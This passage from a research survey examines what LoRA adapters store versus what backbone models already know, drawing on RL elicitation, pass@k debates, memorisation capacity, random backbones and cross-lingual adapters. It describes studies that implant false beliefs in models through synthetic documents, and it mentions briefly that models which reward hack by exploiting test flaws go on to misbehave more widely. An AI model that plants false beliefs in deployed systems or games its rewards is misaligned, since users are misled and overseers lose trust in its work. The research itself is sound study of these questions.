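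Training that supplies little information can still produce an ability the model lacked at the start. A program can learn to play Go better than any person from the rules and the results of its own games, though each result supplies only about one bit. It works out the strategy over millions of games and stores it in its weights. A rank-1 LoRA with 3 million weights could likewise store something the model worked out in training. TinyLoRA's thirteen parameters are too few to do this, however long the training lasted, so TinyLoRA is better evidence of elicitation than the rank-1 result, even though its baselines are less certain.

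Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as RL does for the same performance. They point out that a written solution contains many choices of wording and layout unrelated to its correctness, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of them. In RL, the model samples many solutions, and only the features associated with reward build up over time. This difference between the methods may hold only for elicitation. A comparison on planted secrets, which no backbone can know in advance, tests both methods on information that the adapter has to store.

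### Backbones that need larger updates

The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the backbone. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters. In *How Low Can You Go*, TinyLoRA with u at 4 or below changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K or MATH-500.

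Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining. That would fit the view that the backbone supplies the competence, but some of that competence might be recall of particular problems rather than a general ability to reason. Specialised pretraining in mathematics does not seem to be enough by itself, because DeepSeek-Math-7B also barely responded.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger backbones needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning. In a workshop paper, *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) used RL to train five small models, with at most 1.5 billion weights each, using LoRA at ranks 8, 64 and 256. Each model trained for up to a day on a single GPU. Rank 8 consistently failed. Rank 256 helped three of the models on training problems, but damaged two that had already been heavily trained in mathematics or reasoning.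 In the best case, a model called DeepScaleR rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024.

The rank-8 adapter probably had enough capacity, so this result need not contradict the rank-1 result. One pass over the 7,000 training problems, with eight answers each, supplies at most 56,000 bits, and a rank-8 adapter for such a model has at least hundreds of thousands of weights. Slow learning is a more likely cause. Khan and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank and stopped after about 300 steps, whereas Thinking Machines and Morris and colleagues searched for the best rate at each size. Khan and colleagues also ran each setting only once and did not compare the results with full fine-tuning.

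Khan and colleagues' best result may not involve new reasoning either. DeepScaleR had learned to write long solutions, but this training capped them at 3,584 tokens, and they suggest that the model may have learned to be concise. They conclude that RL mainly exposes latent knowledge. Their results are therefore better evidence of how large an adapter has to be in practice than of where the competence comes from.

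Nearly all the evidence for tiny RL updates comes from mathematics, which is common in pretraining data and has answers that a program can easily check. Morris and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to science or creative writing. There is even less reason to expect 13 parameters to teach a model Sardinian if its backbone was not trained on any Romance language.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

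If RL only makes a model's existing answers more probable, then every adapter trained with RL only elicits what the backbone already knows. Researchers disagree about whether RL does more than this, even when it changes all the weights. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once.

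Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@128 is 92%. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 50% and lowers the rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 25%, but pass@128 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RL did better on the first attempt, but their starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The starting models also assigned high probability to the RL models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions clearly and consistently raised pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses with so many attempts,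 so Yue and colleagues read a starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of those problems, at least one solution was soundly reasoned.

Some of the replies question the measurement. Starting models tend to write longer and less orderly solutions, and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports that a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one starting model's answers but 12.2% of the RL model's. Such a limit can give the RL model a false lead when few attempts are allowed, or hide the starting model's lead when many are. Yue and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Small tests are another weakness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 and concludes that RL does not expand a model's abilities, but a single problem in a set of 30 would produce that difference.

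Other replies accept the totals but examine how they arise. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a growing number of others were no longer solved, so the total can fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the opposite order, in which coverage first shrinks and then expands with prolonged training. The starting point may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL raised pass@32 when it directly followed pretraining and lowered it when it followed SFT. Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in mathematics, but some of those models may have needed more than 32 attempts to outperform their RL-trained versions.

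A model that can solve a problem may still fail it 256 times in a row. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, this will happen 77% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how RL could raise the success rate on such problems. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution in 0.08% of attempts. If RL raises each step to 95%, it completes the solution in 36% of attempts. Measured by pass@256, this would look like a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

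*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but it used guidance from a teacher, which adds outside information. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is a harder case for Yue and colleagues. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts, then solved all of them after RL in several stages. The model may have combined steps it already knew, or it may have learned a new strategy during training and stored it in its weights. Training a TinyLoRA on the same puzzles would help decide between these explanations. If training 26 bytes were enough to solve them, the backbone must already have contained nearly all of the strategy, even though it had failed every time.

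## Experiments that store new facts in adapters

An ordinary adapter is millions of times larger than TinyLoRA's 26 bytes, so it could hold a lot of information that its backbone lacks. To measure how much, researchers train adapters on content that no backbone could already contain, such as random tokens, invented phone numbers and deliberate falsehoods. If the adapted model reproduces this content, the adapter must hold it.

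### How many bits fit in one weight

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Nothing about one token helps to predict the next. A model that has never seen a sequence therefore needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it, and any saving must come from memory. Tan and colleagues define the memorised bits of a sequence x as

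m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

where ℓ(x) is the number of bits the adapted model needs to encode x. If it needs 104 bits, the adapter has memorised 600.

Pretrained backbones initially need well above 704 bits to encode a random sequence, because they give gibberish a low probability. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits on average, so an adapter must first reduce this by 364 bits, which the formula does not count. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data and found less than 0.25 memorised bits in each.

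An adapter's capacity was measured by adding sequences until the number of bits it stored stopped growing. One adapter with 197,000 weights stored 620,000 bits from a dataset of 1.4 million bits. With four times as much data, it stored 653,000 bits. The table shows results for a small language model with 2.2 million weights after 256,000 training steps.

| Method | Trained weights | Bits stored per trained weight |
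|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2,200,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

In each layer of a language model, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. With about the same number of weights, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much (2.27 bits against 0.53), although the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate there. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter changes the model's state at a position directly, whereas an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier positions.

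Pretraining does not seem to create this capacity, since an adapter on a random backbone stored slightly more once it could also rescale the backbone's output.

All of these figures are lower bounds because they were still rising by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time when training ended. After 16,000 steps, they were 14% to 34% lower than in the table. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight after much shorter training.

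A rank-16 LoRA on every matrix of a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights. At 2 bits each, it can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The file takes up 80 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so about an eighth of it is usable storage. This capacity estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the adapter has room for many facts. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss of a language model at around 1 bit per token, and at that rate 80 million bits could store about 80 million tokens of ordinary text word for word.

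### Phone numbers, false statements and recent papers

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested material closer to what people might want to store. One dataset, PhoneBook, pairs fictional names with random phone numbers, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. Another, CounterFact, contains statements that contradict what the backbone learned in pretraining, such as "Paris is in Italy." They trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

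At a given rank, performance held until the amount of material passed a certain point, then dropped sharply. Higher ranks could take more material before the drop. The adapters should have been nowhere near full at that point, although it looks as if they were filling up. An entry in PhoneBook takes at least about 20 tokens, so 20,000 tokens contain no more than about 1,000 phone numbers. Ten random digits carry 33 bits, so the whole phone book comes to about 33,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 6 million weights and, at 2 bits each, room for about 12 million bits.

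Short training is a more likely cause. Back and colleagues trained every adapter for 1,500 steps of eight examples, or about 12 passes through 1,000 entries. That is close to the 11.4 passes that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's adapter needed on average before it first produced a medical code that was new to the backbone. By contrast, a rank-1 adapter with only 550,000 weights, trained on Qwen2.5-0.5B, stored 98% of 800 random sequences, which contain 563,000 bits, after training on each sequence about 160 times. Back and colleagues say that their limits apply to a fixed training setup, so their curves are better read as showing how much an adapter of each rank learns in a given time than how much it can hold.

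This may also explain an apparent conflict over rank. Back and colleagues found that the most material an adapter could learn, divided by its number of weights, peaked at low ranks such as 4. Tan and colleagues found that bits per weight rose from rank 1 to rank 16. But once an adapter in the first experiment learns all 20,000 tokens, raising its rank adds weights without increasing its score. This ceiling could cause at least some of the decline at high ranks. The two groups agree on placement. MLP adapters beat attention adapters in every setting that Back and colleagues tried, and adapters on the first half of the layers generally beat those on the second half.

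Their third dataset, PaperQA, contains the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers and 450 questions about them, with answers marked from 0 to 10 by GPT-4.1. The form of the training data turned out to matter a great deal:

| Training data | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| 40 questions and answers | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
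| Original text, summaries, rewrites, and questions and answers | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and answers from the original text, so they should contain little information that the text lacked. The adapters trained on the original text had 1,000 steps to memorise a very small amount of text, and they probably stored much of the content in a form that the model could not easily use to answer questions. The question-and-answer training also had the advantage of matching the test's format, and some of its questions may have resembled the test questions.

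Back and colleagues also trained adapters on five Qwen3 backbones. Scores rose clearly from 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights and from 8 to 14 billion, but very little from 1.7 to 8 billion. Back and colleagues suggest that backbone size matters less because the adapter stores the facts. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the backbone's contribution, because a rank-16 adapter is larger on a larger model and the best training length varied from 250 to 1,000 steps. Two thirds of the questions also require comprehension or inference, which the backbone presumably has to supply.

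Text stored in an adapter still helps a model much less than text in its prompt. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long articles and stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% without the text, 42.4% with a single adapter trained on it, and 70.2% with the text in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26.1%, 44.1% and 72.9%.

### What happens to the model's other abilities

An adapter may damage other abilities long before it reaches its limit for storing new facts. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21,036 questions based on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer under ten prompts, and highly known if it always did. They trained rank-1 adapters on up to 3,000 unknown facts and tested the adapted models on MMLU, a multiple-choice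 exam in many subjects, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives percentages.

| New facts | New facts learned | MMLU | TruthfulQA (one correct option) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 68.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
| 100 | 98 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 100 | 64.9 | 29.0 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 57.9 | 29.4 |

The adapters learned nearly all the facts, but learning any number of them did harm. TruthfulQA scores fell from the first fact onwards, and learning ten facts lowered MMLU scores more than learning 500 did. Lack of capacity cannot be the reason, because a rank-1 adapter on this model's MLP matrices has about 1.9 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, that is over 1,200 bits for each of the 3,000 facts.

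The model's answers suggest a different cause. Training seems to have taught it to answer every question briefly and confidently, often with something from the training set or a related subject. After training on ten facts, it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. The original model declined to answer 15% of the time, but most adapted models almost never did. Adding ten paraphrases of each question helped the model learn 99% of the 3,000 facts, but its MMLU score fell further, to 44.1%.

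Even here, some of the adapter's effect was elicitation. After training on 50 unknown facts, the model consistently gave correct answers to 241 questions it had always got wrong. In 60% of these cases, or about 145, the answer was not among the 50 it was trained on, so the adapter could not have stored it. Some of the correct answers were to questions that the original model had declined to answer. The same training also made 392 highly known facts unknown. An adapter that stores 50 facts can evidently make several hundred others easier or harder to retrieve.

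Pletenev and colleagues found similar trends in a smaller set of tests on a Mistral model, but they report only one rank and learning rate, and other training setups may do less harm. For example, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. Any changes in the copies' scores on MMLU and on tests of science and mathematics were within the noise.

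### Whether a model can reason with a stored fact

A model may be able to recite a phone number without being able to use it in any other way. For a stored fact to count as domain knowledge, the model should also use it when not asked about it directly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this by training models to accept false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The backbone cannot be the source of such a fact because it had learned the correct version.

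Their method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first writes a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. It then writes thousands of documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the fact when discussing unrelated subjects. In the main experiments, they implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

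They tested whether models used the facts in three kinds of task. For example, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents generally answered in line with the false fact. Most exceptions involved facts that contradicted basic science or history. AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly to replace single statements, did poorly on all three kinds of task.

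The bakery estimate depends on both the adapter, which can supply only the temperature, and the backbone, which has to supply what heat does to ovens and how to build up a budget. It is hard to be sure how much of the estimate is reasoning, though, because the description of the false world included implications of the fact, and some of the 40,000 documents may well be about bakery safety. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of the same description. This could mean that variety makes a fact easier to reason with, or that it leaves fewer implications for the model to work out.

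Putting the false fact in the prompt also changed the answers to these tasks. But when a second model argued against the fact over four turns, prompted models often gave it up, while most trained models kept it. Telling a trained model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false also made little difference.

However, the backbone's original knowledge can still surface. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. This might be expected, since the inverse square law is still in W and different questions can elicit either law.

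Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside a smaller Llama model by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented events dated after the end of the backbone's training data and three of the five sets of invented events from before it. Facts that do not strongly conflict with the backbone's existing knowledge thus seem easiest to store as if they were genuine. However, a probe can also pick up the unusual style of synthetic documents, so detection does not prove that the model treats a fact as false.

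Sutradhar and Roger asked whether the fact needs to be in the weights. They fine-tuned a single model on documents about many false facts, with a short statement of the relevant fact before each document. Then they put new false facts in the prompt. The original model acted on a new fact without naming the prompt as its source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the prompt, so training had taught the model only a general habit of treating such statements as known.

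Models trained on the particular fact still had advantages over the model trained on many facts. They held to the fact better when challenged. They also did better with events that happened after the backbone's training data ended, while the other model tended to attribute these to the prompt. But they became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, an ability the model trained on many facts largely kept.

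A stored statement may also fail to influence what a model learns later. Models that learn to reward hack, which means earning training reward by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect the model from the wider misbehaviour. That statement is closer to a value than to a fact about the world, and Slocum and colleagues had not tested implanted values.

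### Storing secrets and learning addition

A model has to learn facts such as phone numbers one at a time, because knowing 1,000 numbers does not help with the next one, whereas practising a skill such as addition on some problems can make it better at others. Tan and colleagues measured how much adapters store about individual training examples when learning facts and when learning skills, and compared SFT with GRPO, a common RL method. Both methods trained a rank-4 LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each question and received a reward for each correct one.

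One experiment tested whether adapters store facts by hiding secret codes among questions about personnel records. The answers to the ordinary questions were in the prompt, but each code appeared only as the correct answer to a training question. Two adapters, one trained with SFT and the other with GRPO, answered all the ordinary test questions correctly. The SFT adapter had also stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the eight-digit codes, while the GRPO adapter had stored none.

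A random two-digit code carries 6.6 bits. SFT stored 5.4 of them when a code appeared four times in the training set, and nearly all of them when it appeared more often. An eight-digit code carries 26.4 bits, of which SFT stored 4.5 after one appearance and 23.8 after 16. Under GRPO, the model could learn a code only if it guessed it correctly and received a reward. For a code that appeared 64 times, it made 1,536 guesses over three passes, of which at most ten were right, and it never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

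These results fit Thinking Machines' argument that a reward supplies at most about one bit per answer, but the limit applies to learning answers that the model doesn't already produce. For two-digit codes, each correct guess made the code slightly more probable, so longer training might have stored some of them. In practice, this training couldn't store a private eight-digit identifier, because the model would almost never guess it.

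The skill was three-digit addition, and the backbone already solved 77% of the test problems. SFT raised this to between 93.5% and 96%, and GRPO to 94%. To see what the adapters had stored about particular problems, Tan and colleagues measured how many fewer bits each adapter needed to encode its training answers than to encode the same number of unseen answers. They used adapters trained on other problems to correct for chance differences between the two sets. SFT stored roughly 193 bits about its 2,000 training problems, and GRPO roughly 57. GRPO stored something this time because the model often produced the right answer, and each reward reinforced that whole answer.

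Both totals are tiny for an adapter with 2.2 million weights, which should be able to store more than 4 million bits. The totals leave out whatever the adapters learned about addition in general, but that was probably little, because the backbone could already add in most cases and training mainly corrected its format and remaining errors. An adapter can therefore use almost none of its capacity when its backbone already has most of the skill being trained.

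### Datasets the size of a domain

Medicine, law and programming each involve both facts and skills, and far more text than these experiments used. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gave an influential early answer to whether LoRA can absorb that much. LoRA often learned less than full fine-tuning but better preserved the model's other abilities, and its rank controlled the balance between learning and preservation.

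Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets that resemble pretraining, but argues that most fine-tuning involves much less data. It trained Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked reasoning, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank LoRA learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning throughout. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

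A LoRA can also do badly for reasons unrelated to its capacity. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both is unfair to one of them. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank does not help. An adapter with 250 million weights on the attention matrices did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP matrices. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later studies did so, which probably made LoRA look weaker than it is.

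The capacity measurements partly support each position. A rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much per weight as full fine-tuning, but the rank-1 and attention-only adapters stored 40% to 50% less. Total size matters more than these differences. At 1 bit per token, a billion tokens of text contain a billion bits, over 12 times what the 40-million-weight adapter can hold. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 700 million weights and could hold about 1.4 billion bits. This calculation overstates the capacity needed, because a model can learn a domain without memorising every word written about it. Thinking Machines considers it an open question how much capacity supervised learning requires.

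Its experiments also test skills more than facts. Tulu 3 mainly trains instruction following and OpenThoughts 3 trains reasoning, and a pretrained model can already do both to some extent. LoRA could match full fine-tuning on such data and still fall short on a medical library full of details new to the backbone. A direct test would compare the two methods on large collections of new facts, with a good learning rate for each method, and score recall of those facts separately from general reasoning.

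Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) also studied a skill. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, they trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 types of event. The adapters improved the sorting and left scores on general knowledge, science and instruction following close to the backbone's. Those scores held steady partly because the researchers selected the training settings that beat the backbone on every test.

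The labels needed little of the adapter's storage. Choosing among 35 types takes at most 5.1 bits, so all 200,000 labels contain at most about a million bits, while an adapter of this size has room for roughly 160 million. Before training, the backbone already wrote the correct type for 77% of the test headlines, but it gave the correct name the highest probability of the 35 for only 53%. Training improved the 53% figure and the reliability of the probabilities more than it improved the written answers, so the adapter seems mostly to have adjusted how the backbone expressed judgements it could already make. Ashkboos and colleagues also tried training on a larger model's written reasoning along with the labels. This gave the adapter far more text to learn from, but the resulting models sorted headlines less well than those trained on the labels alone.

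## Experiments that replace or remove one of the two parts

Researchers can also test what a competence depends on by changing either the backbone or the adapter and keeping the other fixed. If an adapter on a backbone of random weights performs as well as a fully trained network, pretraining cannot have supplied the competence. A drop in performance is harder to interpret. Weights that were trained together come to depend on each other, so the pair can stop working even if the backbone or the adapter still contains everything required for the task.

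### Adapters on random backbones

Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, filled networks with random numbers, froze them and trained LoRA adapters on top. Each layer of their system, LottaLoRA, computes

h_out = βW_seed h_in + (α/r)BA h_in

where h_in and h_out are the layer's input and output, and W_seed contains the random weights. The number β, which training also adjusts, sets how much the random weights contribute. Training also changes the output layer and, in language models, the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token.

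Hazan and colleagues report that LottaLoRA recovered 96–100% of the performance of full training on nine benchmarks. The table shows results for six of them, all with random backbones. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Adapter on random backbone | Full training | Share of weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
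| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8% correct | about 98% correct | 3.65% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.832 AUROC | 0.836 AUROC | 3.7% |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 87.7% correct | 90.8% correct | 38.3% |
| Molecular properties (MolHIV) | 0.756 AUROC | 0.776 AUROC | 10.9% |
| Subjects of scientific papers | 70.1% correct | 71.9% correct | 35.6% |
| Control of a simulated runner | error of 0.0271 | error of 0.0272 | 37.5% |

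A random network contains no knowledge of molecules or intensive care, so the trained weights must hold whatever these models learned. On three of the six tasks, though, those weights make up more than a third of the network, which is a large share for an adapter. The random weights may also contribute little. The full intensive-care network has 92,930 weights, but a fully trained version with 2,210 weights scored 0.831, about the same as the 0.832 that LottaLoRA reached with 3,482 trained weights.

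On MNIST, Hazan and colleagues also set every backbone weight to zero. Each layer then computes only the BA term, so the adapter is a complete small network. At rank 8 it reached 96.3%, within the 95.4% to 96.8% range for random backbones. Adapters that had trained with a random backbone also averaged 96.3% after the researchers removed the backbone.

But an adapter can learn to use a random backbone if this helps during training. In another experiment, Hazan and colleagues trained one adapter on three random backbones in turn, using the digits 1 to 3 with the first, 4 to 6 with the second and 7 to 9 with the third. With each backbone, the trained adapter recognised 97–99% of that backbone's digits and misread other digits as one of those three. The backbones contained no information about digits, but the adapter had learned to use their random weights to identify which group of digits to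 predict. The predictions therefore depended on both parts, although all the learning was in the adapter.

An adapter also has trouble learning if its backbone keeps changing. When Hazan and colleagues drew new random backbone weights after each pass through the data, accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 95.5% at rank 8, but from 92.6% to 68.0% at rank 2. Using four different backbones within every batch reduced the rank-8 score to 56.3%. The researchers suggest that a larger adapter can learn the task on its own, whereas a smaller one needs a stable backbone. A rank-8 adapter scores 96.3% with no backbone at all, so the drop to 56.3% must have happened because the changing weights disrupted training, not because the adapter lacked capacity.

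### Where random backbones fall short

Two of the nine benchmarks used pretrained backbones. In one, a vision model pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, sorted photographs of flowers. In the other, the language model DistilBERT judged film reviews. Replacing the ImageNet weights with random noise lowered the flower score by about 40 percentage points, so a large part of that performance depended on pretraining.

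The figure of 96–100% does not hold on the ninth benchmark, predicting text from Wikipedia. Hazan and colleagues trained language models of five sizes from scratch on the WikiText-103 collection. At the largest size, nominally 900 million weights, full training reached a loss of 4.55 bits per token, and rank-8 adapters on a random backbone reached 5.70. The 1.15-bit difference means that the fully trained model typically gave the correct token about 2.2 times as much probability.

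This gap was 1.35 bits at 300 million weights, and Hazan and colleagues expect it to keep shrinking in larger models. But it was only 0.91 bits in the smallest model, so it does not shrink consistently with size. Both kinds of model made one pass through about 141 million tokens, which is very little text for 900 million weights. With more text, the gap would probably widen, because full training can store what it learns in far more weights.

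Hazan and colleagues stress that the largest random backbone, with 3.6 million LoRA weights, did much better than a fully trained model with 3 million weights in total, which had a loss of 7.22 bits. But the 3.6 million figure leaves out the trained embeddings. With them, the part of the model that one has to store takes up 109 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 54 million weights. A fully trained model with about half as many weights, roughly 28 million, did better than the random backbone, with a loss of 5.42 bits.

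### Storage without pretraining

*How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (2026), the first version of a study of adapter capacity by Tan and colleagues, concluded that an adapter needs a structured backbone even to memorise random tokens. The same LoRA memorised 98% of its data on a backbone pretrained on Wikipedia text, 79% on one pretrained on artificial sequences, and 29% on a random one. Full fine-tuning of the random network memorised 99%, so the data were not the obstacle. Tan and colleagues reasoned that an adapter can only change a model in directions the backbone already supports, and that a random backbone has few useful ones.

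The later version reverses this conclusion. Tan and colleagues also trained one number that multiplies all the model's output scores. The table shows how many bits each trained weight stored after this change.

| Backbone | Fixed output scale | Trained output scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.71 | 3.23 |
| Pretrained on artificial sequences | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| Pretrained on Wikipedia text | 2.80 | 2.96 |

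A rough calculation shows why the scale of the scores matters so much. The random network's final state is a list of 192 numbers, which normalisation typically scales to a length of about √192, or 13.9. The weights that score each token have a standard deviation of 0.02, so each token's vector has a length of about 0.02 × 13.9 = 0.28. A token's score is the dot product of these two vectors, so it can't exceed about 13.9 × 0.28 = 3.9. If the other 2,047 tokens score near zero, even this maximum gives the correct token a probability of only about 2%. Encoding that token then takes at least about 5.5 bits, however well the adapter has memorised it. Multiplying every score by five would raise the maximum probability to nearly 1.

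The first experiment had therefore measured a limit on the output scores. Pretraining normally removes this limit by enlarging the weights, and LottaLoRA avoids it because it trains the output layer. Tan and colleagues advise anyone comparing backbones to check for such fixed scales before attributing results to what a backbone has learned.

### Why generalisation is different

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that LoRA can turn even a random network into any smaller target network, provided the rank is high enough. The simplest case has no nonlinear functions. A frozen network with L layers multiplies its input by the matrices W₁ to W_L, and the target is a single matrix W*. The difference between them is

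E = W* − W_L … W₁

If each of the L layers receives a rank-R adapter, the ranks add up across layers, so the adapters can match the target exactly when RL is at least the rank of the error E. This holds under a mild condition that random matrices almost always satisfy.

Suppose the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000 and the frozen network has ten layers. If the network is random, E almost certainly has rank 1,000, so each adapter needs rank 100. The ten adapters then have 2 million weights, twice as many as the target, so they have room to hold all of it. If the frozen network is already close to the target, so that E has rank 50, adapters of rank 5 are enough. These have 100,000 weights in total and supply only a correction to the frozen network.

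For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the proof makes the biases so large that most layers have no negative values to replace. Those layers then behave like plain matrix multiplication, and the remaining layers supply the target's nonlinear steps. Zeng and Lee also extend the result to a simplified Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. But their theorems prove only that suitable adapters exist, and training on a limited number of examples may not find them.

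Their experiments on language tasks show how large this difference can be. They trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a text model with 110 million weights, in its pretrained form and with random weights. At rank 6, the random version judged whether a film review was positive with 79.9% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the pretrained one. Many of these reviews can be classified from individual words such as "awful". On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the random version scored 54.4% and the pretrained one 86.8%. On recognising paraphrases, the random version scored 69.6%, close to the 68.4% from always giving the more common answer, while the pretrained one scored 89.2%. Raising the rank from 2 to 6 improved the random version's score on sentence relations by only 2.1 points.

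These results and LottaLoRA appear to conflict because the two studies make different comparisons. Hazan and colleagues mostly compared their adapters with networks trained only on the same task data. Zeng and Lee compared theirs with a model that had also been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. A network cannot learn English from a few thousand sentence pairs, whether all its weights are trained or only an adapter. Some of the gap may come from training settings chosen for pretrained models, or from fixed scales like those in Tan and colleagues' first experiment. These factors are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a similar contrast in grade-school mathematics with several kinds of programs.

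An adapter can therefore store information without a pretrained backbone, and it can learn a task if the training data contain everything the task requires. For harder tasks, it needs a pretrained backbone. A medical LoRA may store the details of its training records, but it could not interpret a new patient's notes if its backbone were random.

### Removing or exchanging language adapters

The opposite experiment keeps the backbone and changes the adapter. *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU* (Kunz and Holmström, 2024) tested a system that stacks two adapters on a frozen multilingual model. A language adapter learns from Wikipedia text in one language. A task adapter then learns from labelled examples, usually in English, with the English adapter in place. To use the system in Swahili, users replace the English adapter with a Swahili one and keep the task adapter.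 If the parts work as intended, the Swahili adapter supplies the language and the task adapter the task.

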